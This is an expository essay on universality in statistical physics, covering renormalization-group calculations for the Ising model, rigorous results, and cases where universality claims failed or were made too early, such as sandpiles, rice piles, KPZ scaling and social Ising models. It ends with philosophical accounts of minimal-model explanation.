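| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, from K = 2 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Square lattice, from K = 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.211 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
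| Square lattice, from K = 0.31 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.543 | 0.745 |

On the square lattice, a coupling of 0.30 shrinks towards zero under repeated renormalization, while a coupling of 0.31 grows without limit. A fixed point that the chain lacks lies between them, at K* ≈ 0.305. Lattices with a coupling below K* are disordered at large scales and those with a coupling above it are ordered, so K* is the critical coupling of the approximate model.

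The exponent ν, which describes how the correlation length diverges, follows from the slope of the map at the fixed point. That slope is 2 tanh 4K* ≈ 1.68, so each step multiplies a small distance from K* by 1.68. Each step also halves the correlation length in units of the current spacing. If a lattice starts at a distance t from K*, the number of steps it takes to get clearly away is ln(1/t)/ln 1.68 plus a constant. The original correlation length is proportional to 2 raised to that number, which is a power law:

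ξ ∝ t^(−ν), with ν = ln 2 / ln 1.68 ≈ 1.34

The exact value is 1.

### Right structure, wrong numbers

The approximation correctly gives the square lattice one transition at a finite temperature, with a power law on either side. But its critical coupling is 31 per cent too low and its ν is 34 per cent too high.

Reversing the order of the two operations changes the critical coupling but not the exponent. If we remove spins first and then move bonds, the map becomes K' = ln cosh 2K, and its fixed point is 0.609, twice the previous value. The slope there is again 1.68, so ν is still 1.34. Both results follow because the new map is the old one written in terms of 2K. Similarly, real materials in the same universality class have different critical temperatures but the same exponents.

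However, the exponent depends on the accuracy of the map. The flow can remove an error in the initial energy function, but an error in the coarse-graining recurs at every step and directly changes the slope from which the exponent is calculated. Universality can therefore justify using a toy model, but the model's large-scale behavior still has to be calculated accurately.

The size of such an error is also hard to predict. Liu describes an equally crude calculation for percolation, in which each site of a triangular lattice is black or white at random and the question is when the black sites form an infinite connected island. Replacing each triangle of three sites by its majority colour gives the correct critical probability of ½ and an exponent ν of 1.355, only 1.6 per cent above the exact value of 4/3. For the Ising model, Kenneth Wilson reduced the error by keeping 217 different couplings,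 which gave exponents within about 0.2 per cent of Onsager's.

### Relevant and irrelevant couplings

A map with two couplings is enough to show why details lose their influence. Return to the checkerboard calculation, but this time include a coupling L between diagonal neighbours from the start. If K is small, removing half of the spins produces a nearest-neighbour coupling of about 2K², a diagonal coupling of about K² and a negligible four-spin term. Diagonal neighbours on the old lattice are nearest neighbours on the new one, so the old L adds to the new K:

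K' = 2K² + L
L' = K²

This map leaves out a great deal, but it has a fixed point at K = 1/3, L = 1/9. Near that point, each step multiplies a departure in one direction by 1.72, which makes that direction relevant. Each step multiplies a departure in the other direction by −0.39, so the departure changes sign each time and quickly shrinks toward zero.

Without a diagonal coupling, the model is critical at K = 0.392. Its couplings (K, L) then go from (0.392, 0) to (0.307, 0.154), (0.343, 0.095) and (0.330, 0.118), approaching the fixed point. If we add a diagonal coupling of 0.05, the critical value of K drops to 0.367, because the diagonal bonds also help align the spins. The couplings now go from (0.367, 0.05) to (0.319, 0.135), (0.339, 0.102) and (0.331, 0.115), approaching the same fixed point.

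The diagonal coupling has thus raised the critical temperature by about 7 per cent. It has no effect on ν, which depends only on the factor of 1.72 at the fixed point. (The spacing grows by √2 per step here, so ν is ln √2 / ln 1.72, or 0.64. This is too low, while the bond-moving result was too high.)

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, quotes a more general form of this result from Kadanoff. Suppose the magnetization of the original model is a function m₀(h, t) of the magnetic field h and the relative distance t from the critical temperature. With a second-neighbour coupling it becomes

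m = a m₀(b h, c t)

where the constants a, b and c depend on the coupling. The curve keeps its shape, and only the units on its axes change. This is why data from different fluids can fall on one curve after rescaling, and why the constants themselves tell us nothing about other members of the class.

Fully describing the Ising model near its critical point takes infinitely many couplings, but almost all directions in the space of couplings are irrelevant. Only two are relevant, the temperature and the magnetic field, and an experimenter has to adjust both to reach the critical point. For a fluid, the corresponding quantities are temperature and pressure. If one step increases the lattice spacing by a factor of b, the departures of temperature and field from their critical values grow by factors of b^(y_t) and b^(y_h). The numbers y_t and y_h determine all six exponents in the table of the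 previous section.

### Why dimension, symmetry and range usually survive

Changing the number of dimensions changes the coarse-graining map itself, whereas adding a diagonal bond only changes where the flow starts. In d dimensions the bond-moving calculation merges 2^(d−1) parallel bonds into one, and the map becomes K' = ½ ln cosh(2^d K). For d = 1 this is the chain formula, which has no fixed point at a finite temperature. For d = 3 the slope at the fixed point is 1.92, compared with 1.68 for d = 2.

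Symmetry restricts where the flow can go. If the energy and the rule for forming blocks are both symmetric between up and down, no number of steps can create a preference for one direction, so the magnetic field stays at zero without any adjustment. A magnet whose spins can point in any direction has a larger symmetry, which rules out more couplings, and it flows to a different fixed point. Even a slight preference for one axis breaks that symmetry. In three dimensions this change is relevant and takes the magnet to the Ising class.

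The range of the interaction matters only if it has no limit. If each spin interacts with others up to ten sites away, blocks much wider than ten sites interact almost entirely with their immediate neighbours, through an ordinary short-range coupling. But a coupling that falls as a power of the distance has the same form at every scale, so coarse-graining cannot shorten it. If it falls slowly enough, it is relevant, and even a chain has a transition above zero temperature, for example when the coupling falls as the inverse square of the distance.

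These arguments explain why the three properties matter, but they don't prove that nothing else does. To prove that, one would need to list all the relevant and marginal directions at the fixed point and show that none remain after fixing the dimension, the symmetry and the range.

### Kadanoff's blocks and Wilson's flow

Kadanoff introduced the idea of block spins in 1966. He grouped neighbouring spins near the critical point into blocks, gave each block a single spin, and assumed that the blocks interact by the same formula as the original spins, with a new temperature and field. The free energy is the quantity from which the magnetization and specific heat follow by differentiation. A block b sites wide contains b^d spins, so Kadanoff's assumption implies that the free energy per spin obeys

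f(t, h) = b^(−d) f(b^(y_t) t, b^(y_h) h)

All the relations between exponents follow from this formula. For instance, the magnetization is the derivative of f with respect to h, and choosing b so that b^(y_t) t has size 1 gives its exponent, β = (d − y_h)/y_t. In two dimensions y_t is 1 and y_h is 15/8, so β is 1/8, which agrees with Yang's proof. But Kadanoff had no way to calculate y_t and y_h. Fisher, whom Liu quotes, recalled that attempts to turn the idea into a calculation seemed to "run rapidly into insuperable difficulties".

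The checkerboard calculation shows one such difficulty, since the blocks do not interact by the same formula as the spins. Wilson's papers of 1971 and the following years dropped the assumption that they do. They let every possible coupling appear and treated coarse-graining as a flow through the space of all energy functions. The formula then needs to stay the same only at a fixed point, and the exponents follow from the growth factors there. Kadanoff had explained why the exponents are related. Wilson's version made it possible to compute them and explained why systems with different starting energies share them.

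### Near four dimensions

Computing exponents still requires an approximation, and Wilson and Fisher found a more systematic one in 1972. They treated the number of dimensions as a continuous variable and started just below four.

Physicists replace the spins with a smoothly varying field φ, representing their local average. Its energy contains a term (∇φ)², which penalizes rapid variation, and terms proportional to φ² and φ⁴. Odd powers are absent because up and down are equivalent. Without the φ⁴ term, the theory is Gaussian and exactly solvable. If we rescale φ to keep the coefficient of (∇φ)² fixed, enlarging the scale by a factor b in d dimensions multiplies the φ⁴ coupling u by b^(4−d). The coupling is therefore irrelevant above four dimensions, where the exponents take their mean-field values, marginal in four, and relevant below four.

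In 4 − ε dimensions with small ε, u grows slowly at first, and a second effect then stops it. In suitable units, the rate of change of u with the logarithm of the scale is

εu − 3u²

which is zero at u = ε/3. This fixed point is close to the Gaussian one, so the calculation needs only small corrections to a solvable theory. The growth exponent of the temperature falls from y_t = 2 to 2 − ε/3, and since ν = 1/y_t,

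ν = 1/2 + ε/12 + ...

Three dimensions correspond to ε = 1. The first correction raises ν from the mean-field value of 0.5 to 0.583, and the second raises it to 0.627. The best current value is 0.630.

That is a good result, although ε = 1 is not small. *Critical Probability Distributions of the order parameter at two loops I* (2025) gives the fixed point to the next order as u = ε/3 + (17/81)ε². At ε = 1 the second term is 63 per cent of the first, and the series for the exponents eventually diverge. Physicists trust the expansion in three dimensions because careful summation of the series gives exponents that agree with simulations, experiments and the conformal bootstrap, which is an independent method.

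### What mathematicians have proved

The central limit theorem and the chain formula are rigorous. *Universal rotational invariance of two-point functions in cubic lattice models* (Qiu, 2026) describes the renormalization group as a deep but non-rigorous way of understanding critical behaviour in most other systems. How much mathematicians have proved depends strongly on the number of dimensions.

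The theory is most secure above four dimensions. In 1982 Michael Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich independently proved that averages of critical Ising spins over large regions become Gaussian. Duminil-Copin gives a bound on the deviation from Gaussian behavior that shrinks as L^(4−d) for regions of size L, the same rate at which the φ⁴ coupling should shrink. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin extended the result to four dimensions in 2021, where the bound shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of L, as expected for a marginal coupling. None of these proofs uses a renormalization flow. Krzysztof Gawędzki and Antti Kupiainen made block averaging rigorous in the 1980s, but their method works only for models that start close to the Gaussian one.

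In two dimensions, mathematicians can often prove more than the renormalization argument predicts, but their methods depend on special properties of particular models. Dmitry Chelkak and Stanislav Smirnov used identities peculiar to the Ising model to prove that the critical model becomes conformally invariant at large scales. Conformal invariance is the angle-preserving symmetry that the bootstrap assumes. In *Conformal invariance of the planar four-state Potts model and its random-cluster representation*, Averous, Duminil-Copin and colleagues (2026) proved it for a version of the model in which each spin has four possible values. They call such proofs remarkably scarce.

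The closest thing to a theorem about universality is a result on the random-cluster model, in which each bond of a lattice is open or closed and every connected cluster of open bonds contributes a factor q to the probability. At q = 1 this is ordinary percolation, and at q = 2 giving each cluster a random spin yields the Ising model. *Universality of Large-Scale Geometry For Critical Random-Cluster Models* (Hansen and Manolescu, 2026) proves that for every q from 1 to 4, the boundaries of large clusters have the same statistics on square, triangular, hexagonal and many other periodic lattices, up to a difference of at most a power of the lattice spacing. The proof changes one lattice into another by repeatedly replacing a triangle of bonds with a three-pointed star, which preserves the probabilities.

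This is universality in the full physical sense, with a rate of convergence, but only for a restricted set of changes. Every face of the lattice must fit inside a circle of the same size, and the geometry determines the strength of each bond. The theorem does not cover second-neighbour couplings, but rigorous renormalization near the two-dimensional Ising fixed point can treat them when they are weak.

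Neither paper's argument depends on knowing the limiting statistics for general q. Qiu notes OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that cluster boundaries on the square lattice, including those of ordinary bond percolation, become conformally invariant. The preprint is part of a collection of results from an internal AI model, which OpenAI introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Hansen and Manolescu do not take the preprint into account, and describe the limit as conjectural for values of q other than 2 and 4.

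Much less is known in three dimensions, the case that includes ordinary fluids and magnets. Aizenman, Duminil-Copin and Vladas Sidoravicius proved in 2015 that the magnetization falls to zero without a jump. In November 2026 Qiu proved that correlations in the Ising model and several related models become the same in every direction at large distances, even though the lattice favours certain axes. Renormalization theory had predicted this, because it treats the lattice's preferred directions as an irrelevant detail. A computer has checked Qiu's main results.

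Qiu's proof compares two sets of mirror planes in the cubic lattice, one parallel to its faces and one diagonal to them. Each set limits how correlations can vary with direction, and at large scales the two limits together allow no variation. The argument neither uses nor determines the critical exponents. No one has proved that the critical correlations follow a single power law, so the existence of the exponent η is also unproved.

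Mathematicians also know little about the flow itself. *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations* (Arz, 2026) studies a rule that replaces each block of four spins on the square lattice with one. If all four agree, the new spin takes their value, and if they split evenly, a coin toss sets it. If three agree, the new spin takes the minority value with probability α. Arz proved that for α between 0 and 1/4, the flow leads to independent spins above the critical temperature and to complete order below that temperature, as physicists expect.

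For α between 1/4 and 1/2, the flow leads to independent spins from every starting temperature, even when the original lattice is magnetized. Once the blocks are much larger than the correlation length, their spins are almost independent. If these spins have a small average m, the next step changes it to about (3/2 − 2α)m. The average grows by 30 per cent per step at α = 0.1 but shrinks by 30 per cent at α = 0.4, where the rule erases the magnetization it should preserve. Arz's result shows that even a symmetric rule that respects unanimous blocks can fail, so Batterman's remark that almost any averaging scheme will do is too generous.

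The behavior at the critical point for α below 1/4, the case that matters most for universality, is still unknown. A more basic problem is that Wilson's flow through a space of energy functions can be undefined. Aernout van Enter, Roberto Fernández and Alan Sokal proved that, in part of the Ising model's low-temperature region, a single step can produce spins that don't follow any well-behaved energy function, although their probabilities still make sense. Nobody knows in general whether the flow is well defined at the critical point.

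### Four requirements

Someone who wants to justify a toy model by universality needs four things:

1. A named large-scale quantity. For the Ising model this can be a critical exponent or a rescaled curve, and for the central limit theorem it is the distribution of a large sum. A general claim that two systems "behave alike" is not specific enough, because they may share an exponent and differ in their critical temperatures.

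2. A coarse-graining that preserves this quantity. Removing every second spin from a chain leaves the correlations between the others intact. Arz's rule with a large α destroys the magnetization, so the fact that every lattice ends up at the same fixed point under that rule says nothing about how real magnets behave.

3. A fixed point with few relevant directions. Each relevant direction is a difference between model and target that grows with scale, so someone has to match it deliberately. With two relevant directions this is practical, and an experimenter can do it by adjusting temperature and pressure. With hundreds, the model would have to copy the target in hundreds of respects and would no longer be simple.

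4. Evidence that the model and the target both flow to that fixed point. The existence of a fixed point is not enough, since a Cauchy variable never approaches the Gaussian however many copies we add. For a toy model, it is often possible to calculate the flow. For a real fluid the evidence is mostly indirect, and consists of its dimension and symmetry, the short range of its forces, and measured exponents and data collapse that agree with the model.

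## Where universality fails or was claimed too soon

The renormalization argument applies to a few quantities close to a continuous phase transition. Researchers have often relied on it outside those limits, or concluded from one successful comparison that a system met its conditions. In several cases, a detail they had expected not to matter determined the result.

### What the argument never covered

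A lattice's critical temperature depends on how its sites are connected. *Exact Curie temperature for the Ising model on Archimedean and Laves lattices* (Codello, 2010) calculates it for all eleven Archimedean lattices, which are tilings of regular polygons that look the same from every corner. The number of neighbours per site strongly influences the critical temperature but does not determine it, as *A brief account of the Ising and Ising-like models* (2015) points out. Malarz's simulations in *Curie temperature for an Ising model on Archimedean lattices* gave critical temperatures of 1.25J, 1.40J and 1.45J for three lattices with three neighbours per site. The hexagonal lattice also has three neighbours per site, but its critical temperature is 1.52J. All four lattices belong to the same universality class.

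| Lattice | Neighbours per site | Critical temperature | Reversed spins at half the critical temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal | 3 | 1.52J | 0.05% |
| Square | 4 | 2.27J | 0.10% |
| Triangular | 6 | 3.64J | 0.15% |

The last column follows from the exact magnetization formula for each lattice. Even at the same temperature relative to each lattice's critical point, the triangular lattice has three times as many reversed spins as the hexagonal one. Most reversed spins are isolated at such low temperatures, so their number depends on how many neighbours a spin has. Universality does not help with predictions this far from the critical point.

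Universality does not help with most first-order transitions either. When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density jumps and the correlation length stays finite. Coarse-graining soon reaches blocks larger than that length, so the effects of microscopic details do not have a wide range of scales over which to shrink. Boiling a kilogram takes about 2,260 kilojoules for water and 840 for ethanol, and no shared law connects the two numbers.

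Some first-order transitions are so weak that they look continuous. In the two-dimensional Potts model, which generalizes the Ising model to spins with q possible values, the transition is continuous for q up to 4 and first-order above that. At the transition, the correlation length is about 10 lattice spacings for q = 10 but about 2,500 for q = 5. A simulation of the q = 5 model on a lattice 200 sites wide would show apparent power laws, although the model has no critical point.

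### Details that change the exponents

Griffiths and Kadanoff's hypothesis, that dimension, symmetry and the range of the forces determine the universality class, met a counterexample almost immediately. In 1971 Rodney Baxter solved the eight-vertex model, which is equivalent to two Ising models on interlocking square lattices. One occupies the black squares of a checkerboard and the other the white squares. Wherever a bond between two spins of one lattice crosses a bond of the other, the energy contains an extra term −J₄ s s' t t', the product of all four spins. The correlation-length exponent is then

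ν = π / (4 arctan(exp(2J₄/Tc)))

and β is ν/8. Without the four-spin term, the arctangent is π/4 and the exponents are the Ising values, ν = 1 and β = 0.125. If J₄/Tc is 0.1, ν falls to 0.89 and β to 0.111. If it is −0.1, they rise to 1.14 and 0.143. All these models have the same dimension, symmetry and range of forces, but their exponents vary continuously with the strength of one coupling.

Kadanoff and Franz Wegner explained this within renormalization theory in the same year. The four-spin coupling is marginal, so the model has a line of fixed points instead of one. Renormalization theory still held, but the three properties on the short list were not enough to determine the exponents. Two exponents, η = 1/4 and δ = 15, stay the same along the line, so anyone who measured only those two would have wrongly placed every eight-vertex model in the Ising class.

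Long-range forces can have a similar effect. In a three-dimensional Ising model whose coupling falls with distance as 1/r^p, the critical exponents are those of the ordinary Ising model if p is greater than about 4.96. They change continuously with p between 4.5 and 4.96, and take their mean-field values below 4.5. The attraction between the molecules of a simple fluid falls as 1/r^6, fast enough to keep the fluid in the Ising class.

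Lithium terbium fluoride has the dimension and symmetry of the three-dimensional Ising model, since its magnetic moments lie along a single axis, but it does not share that model's critical exponents. Its moments interact mainly as magnetic dipoles, and this interaction falls only as 1/r³ and changes sign with direction. Anatoly Larkin and David Khmelnitskii calculated in 1969 that such a magnet should show mean-field exponents with logarithmic corrections, and experiments in the 1970s confirmed this.

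### Sand, rice and the shape of a grain

In these examples the theory could identify the detail that mattered, but researchers had no such theory for self-organized criticality, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. An ordinary magnet is critical only if someone sets its temperature correctly. Bak and colleagues suggested that many slowly driven systems reach a critical state by themselves, and that this might explain why power laws and fractals seem so common in nature. They wrote in the original paper that the scaling properties are "insensitive to the parameters of the model" (quoted in Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015, *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*).

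Their example was a sandpile on a square lattice. Grains fall one at a time on random sites. Any site with more than three grains topples and sends one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge are lost. The next grain falls only when this avalanche has ended. After many grains, the number of avalanches of a given size decreases roughly as a power of the size, up to a limit set by the size of the lattice.

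Real sand did not behave this way. Manna's *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality* describes an experiment with a slowly rotating drum, in which the flow of grains had a preferred frequency instead of a power-law spectrum. In another, experimenters dropped sand on a disc and weighed what fell off. Small piles seemed to show scaling, but large ones did not. Pérez, Corral and colleagues add in *On Self-Organized Criticality and Synchronization in Lattice Models of Coupled Dynamical Systems* that even the small piles' apparent power laws were more likely stretched exponentials, which have a characteristic size.

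In *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* (1996), Frette, Christensen and Malthe-Sørenssen, with three colleagues, tested whether the type of grain was responsible. They slowly dropped rice into the narrow gap between two vertical glass plates and measured the energy that each avalanche released inside the pile. They repeated the experiment with grains of different shapes. Long grains gave a power law for large avalanches, with an exponent that Head and Rodgers, in *Stretched exponentials and power laws in granular avalanching*, report as "just greater than 2". For rounder grains, the frequency of an avalanche of energy E was proportional to

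exp(−(x/x₀)^0.43)

where x is E divided by the size of the pile, and x₀ is a constant. The error on the exponent of 0.43 was 0.03.

A power law has a constant slope on a log-log plot. The slope of this function is −0.43 at x = x₀, −1.2 at 10x₀ and −3.1 at 100x₀. If the data cover only a factor of five or so in x, the curve is easy to mistake for a straight line.

Round grains roll and pick up speed, so a moving grain can dislodge others far down the slope. Long grains mostly slide together in clusters, and friction stops them quickly. The sandpile model leaves out kinetic energy, which determined whether its predictions held. Frette and colleagues concluded that self-organized criticality depends on how the grains lose energy and is less universal than its inventors had supposed.

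Later experiments suggested that the conditions were even narrower. *Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles* (2012) compared rice, lentils, quinoa and mung beans. Three of the four appeared to give power laws. The experimenters also required that the distributions from different system sizes scale together and that the measured exponents satisfy a theoretical relation, and only rice passed all three tests. In *Edge effect on the power law distribution of granular avalanches*, changing only the boundary of a pile of long-grained rice replaced the power law with nearly periodic avalanches that spanned the whole pile.

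Even for long grains, the measured exponent of about 2 was hard to explain. The simulation in *Energy avalanches in a rice-pile model* reproduced the shape of the measured distribution but gave an exponent of 1.53. Head and Rodgers built a model that switches between the two kinds of behaviour, as the rice does, but its exponents were between 1.1 and 1.6. One reason for the mismatch may be that grains move preferentially downhill. *Anisotropy and universality* shows that any preference for one direction, however small, moves the Oslo model, the leading rice-pile model, into a different universality class.

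Watkins and colleagues defend self-organized criticality by arguing that the sandpile was only an illustration, and that critics who tested real sand took the name too literally. They also distinguish the original model, whose scaling nobody has managed to determine, from a later one by Manna. The Manna model's exponents do not depend on the lattice or on the exact rules, and the Oslo model has the same ones. *Transition to Self-Organized Criticality in a Rice-Pile Model* adds that a pile can be critical even when its avalanches do not follow a power law, and gives a simulated example.

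These replies support the idea that such systems can exist, and the Manna class is good evidence for that. But they give little support to the original claim that critical states are common in nature. Watkins and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, acknowledge that most of the hard evidence comes from computer models and that it is unclear why a supposedly generic phenomenon is so rarely seen.

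### A match that failed at the fourth moment

The dispute over the rice piles was about whether a power law existed. In a more recent case, the power law and the predicted curve both appeared, but other predictions of the same universality class failed.

The Kardar-Parisi-Zhang (KPZ) class describes how a rough front grows, such as the edge of a burning sheet of paper. Its defining equation for the height h of the front is

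∂h/∂t = D ∇²h + λ(∇h)² + noise

The first term smooths the front, the second makes sloping parts grow at a different rate from flat ones, and the noise roughens it. The distance a disturbance spreads along the front grows as time to the power 2/3, faster than the power of 1/2 for ordinary diffusion.

Magnetization spreads as the same 2/3 power of time in the Heisenberg chain, a line of quantum spins whose three components interact equally. This was surprising because the chain has no noise and nothing in it grows. *High-temperature spin dynamics in the Heisenberg chain* (2019) confirmed an earlier numerical finding that the correlations between spins also follow the KPZ curve, but noted that no theory explained why. Many physicists took the exponent and the curve together as evidence that the chain belongs to the KPZ class.

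In *Dynamics of magnetization at infinite temperature in a Heisenberg spin chain*, Rosenberg, Andersen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a quantum processor with a line of 46 superconducting qubits. They prepared the two halves of the line with opposite average magnetizations, applied up to 23 rounds of operations that mimic the chain, and counted how much magnetization had crossed the middle. They repeated this many times to get the whole distribution of the amount transferred, while most earlier work had looked only at averages and correlations. The average grew with time t as t^(1/z) with z = 1.6 ± 0.1, consistent with the KPZ value of 1.5.

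Higher moments were evidence against the KPZ class. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, as defined here, compares the weight of its tails with a Gaussian's.

| | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, near equilibrium | 0 | −0.05 ± 0.02 |
| KPZ, starting in equilibrium | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| KPZ, starting from a step | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Classical magnet | 0 | −0.07 to 0.03 |

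The measured kurtosis is seven standard errors below the nearer of the two KPZ values. The skewness of exactly zero is weaker evidence, because the experimenters combined each run with its mirror image, which forces that result. But the chain's own symmetry also requires zero skewness, whereas the KPZ distribution for a system in equilibrium is lopsided. When the two halves started further from equilibrium, the skewness was 0.18 ± 0.02, close to the KPZ value for a step. If the experimenters had measured only up to the third moment, this result could therefore have counted as another confirmation of KPZ. Rosenberg and colleagues limit their conclusion to the times they could reach, and see no reason to expect the kurtosis to rise later.

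Takeuchi, Takasan and colleagues (2024) defended the KPZ connection with a stricter test in *Partial yet definite emergence of the Kardar-Parisi-Zhang class in isotropic spin chains*. They agreed that the previous evidence was weak, since 2/3 is a simple fraction that could arise in other ways, and researchers had adjusted the scale of the KPZ curve to fit their data. But KPZ theory also fixes how the scales of different quantities are related, so the group could calculate one constant separately from the correlations and from the variance. The two values agreed in 10,000 simulations of a classical chain of 40,000 spins. Correlations between different places and between different times also matched KPZ theory without further adjustment. A smaller simulation of the quantum chain gave results that agreed with these.

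The skewness and kurtosis still did not match the KPZ predictions. The KPZ laws also failed when the simulated chain started from a state with a local bias toward some directions. The spread slowed to ordinary diffusion after a time that depended on the strength of this bias.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the facts. The KPZ class correctly predicts quantities that involve two points in the chain, but not the full distribution of the magnetization that crosses the middle. A physicist could use a growing front as a toy model for how spin correlations spread, but would misjudge how often unusually large amounts of magnetization cross.

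### Ising models of cities, opinions and markets

In both disputes, physicists could compare exponents and distributions with a theory. The Ising model has also spread to fields where such comparisons are rarely possible. *Model templates within and between disciplines* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2016) contrasts the model's uses within physics, which the renormalization group justifies, with two uses in social science.

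One is a version of Schelling's segregation model by Dietrich Stauffer and Sorin Solomon. Up and down spins on a square lattice represent members of two groups, and tolerance plays the role of temperature. The lower the tolerance, the more strongly a person's decision to move depends on the neighbours' group. Below a critical tolerance the groups separate completely. Stauffer and Solomon inferred that "tiny changes in the environment", such as school integration or new sports centres, might abruptly turn a segregated city into a mixed one.

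The other use is modelling monthly surveys in which people say whether they expect the economy to improve, worsen or stay the same. Each person i holds an opinion a_i of +1, −1 or 0, and each pair of neighbours contributes J(a_i − a_j)² to the energy, so disagreement raises the energy. At a critical coupling of J = 1.68, the model produces fluctuations like those in the surveys. Models of financial markets similarly treat buyers and sellers as up and down spins, and the imbalance between them moves the price.

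Supporters have a reasonable case for such models. The economist Steven Durlauf credits them with drawing attention to peer influence, which economists had neglected when they modelled each person as choosing alone. The models also show that herding can produce sudden collective changes, which may be worth knowing even without any numbers. But Knuuttila and Loettgers conclude that the models mostly reproduce the herding their builders assumed.

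Knuuttila and Loettgers also doubt that social systems have meaningful counterparts to magnetization or specific heat. That objection is only partly convincing, since the average opinion in a survey is an obvious counterpart to magnetization. A more serious problem is the lack of a coarse-graining and of evidence about where it leads. A physicist can measure a magnet's temperature with a thermometer, but nobody has measured the coupling between survey respondents independently of the fluctuations it is supposed to explain. It isn't even clear what dimension to use, because people have distant friends, and adding a small fraction of random long-distance links to a lattice gives the Ising model mean-field exponents.

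Reproducing a pattern is also weak evidence when other mechanisms produce it too. Extreme price changes are far more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts, and Ising-type market models can reproduce this. GARCH, a standard econometric model, can also reproduce it without any interacting traders. In GARCH, large price changes make further large changes more likely for a while.

### Power laws without critical points

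Many claims of criticality outside physics rest on a power law alone, and a power law is easy to produce. Suppose that towns grow at a constant rate, so that a town of age t has size e^(at), and that the chance of a town being older than t is e^(−bt). The chance that a town is larger than x is then

x^(−b/a)

This is an exact power law, although the towns do not influence one another and nothing is near a phase transition.

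Other distributions only look like power laws. If a quantity is the product of many independent random factors, its logarithm is a sum. The central limit theorem makes that sum Gaussian, so the quantity has a lognormal distribution. On a log-log plot this distribution is a parabola, but a wide parabola looks straight over a short stretch. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, the slope changes by only about 0.5 while the quantity grows a hundredfold.

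Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published a stricter procedure in 2009. They estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood instead of drawing a line through the plot. They then generated artificial data from the fitted power law and checked how often the artificial data deviated from it as much as the real data did. Finally, they compared the fit with alternatives such as the lognormal. They tested 24 data sets that others had described as power laws and rejected that description for seven, including those on wealth, wildfires and earthquakes. For many of the rest, the data could not clearly distinguish a power law from the alternatives. In 2019 Anna Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks for a power law in the number of links per node. Only 4 per cent met their strictest standard, and only about half met the weakest.

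Critics answered that these tests are too strict. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues argued that a power law need only hold for the largest values, and found that power-law networks are fairly common under that definition. Martin Gerlach and Eduardo Altmann pointed out that the usual tests assume independent observations and reject true power laws too often when the data are correlated. Both objections are sound. Even the Ising model's magnetization follows its power law exactly only in the limit as the temperature approaches its critical value, so a strict test with enough precise data would reject that law too.

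The objections imply that power laws are more common than the audits suggest, but not that they are better evidence of criticality. Watkins and colleagues explain that in the theory of self-organized criticality, avalanche sizes were originally a substitute for correlations that extend across the whole system, which are harder to measure. Researchers gradually came to treat the two as the same. Some sandpile models in which grains move in only one direction have power-law avalanches but no spatial correlations.

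Even several signs of criticality together can be misleading. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz found that the sizes of bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2, and many neuroscientists took this as evidence that the brain operates near a critical point. Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe later simulated units that did not interact and found similar power laws, along with the scaling relations that others had used as further evidence of criticality.

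### What it takes to establish a class

One exponent is weak evidence of universality because many different processes share it and a short range of data leaves it uncertain. In the quantum-processor experiment, the fit used rounds 10 to 23. Over those rounds, the average should grow by a factor of 1.74 under the KPZ law and 1.52 under ordinary diffusion. A small systematic error could hide that difference. The same caution applies to the power laws that relate a neural network's loss to its size.

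The liquid-crystal experiment on directed percolation, which matched twelve exponents calculated beforehand, is a better example to follow. Where theory also supplies a full distribution, researchers can compare its shape and higher moments, and avoid adjusting scales that the theory already fixes. They should also vary a detail they believe is harmless, as the rice experimenters did with the shape of the grains, and see whether the result changes. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experiments can refute membership in a universality class but never prove it, since no experiment can measure every exponent and curve. A match is therefore stronger evidence when there were more ways it could have failed.

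## What philosophers say the argument shows

The Ising model correctly gives a fluid's critical exponents, although it misdescribes the fluid. Philosophers of science disagree about why this counts as an explanation. Some credit the features that the model and the fluid share, while others credit the demonstration that their differences don't affect the exponents. The disagreement matters most to someone who has a simplified model but no such demonstration.

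### Explaining by showing what doesn't matter

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice took the second view in their 2014 paper *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argued against what they call common-features accounts, which say that a model explains because it gets something right about its target, such as the causes or the mechanism. McKenna (2021) sets out the argument in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. Common-features accounts give the same answer to two questions: how accurate a model must be and what makes it explanatory. Batterman and Rice reply that some models explain because of "a story about why large classes of features are irrelevant".

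Batterman and Rice take the renormalization argument as their template for such a story. In that argument, different systems flow to the same fixed point, so their differences have no effect. They want the story to answer three questions: why the shared features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share these features at all.

### A fluid made of marching particles

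Their main example is a lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid. In the usual version, identical particles move on a grid where every site has six neighbours. At each tick, every particle moves one site ahead. When particles meet, they change direction by fixed rules that preserve their number and total momentum. For instance, two particles that collide head-on leave along a line at 60 degrees to their original one.

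Averages over large blocks of sites flow like a liquid, even though molecules don't follow the automaton's rules. Leo Kadanoff, Guy McNamara and Gianluigi Zanetti found in 1989 that the automaton reproduces the parabolic profile of smooth flow through a pipe. The momentum is greatest in the middle, falls to three quarters of that value halfway to the wall, and reaches zero at the wall. Real fluids show the same profile because they obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which have no terms for individual molecules.

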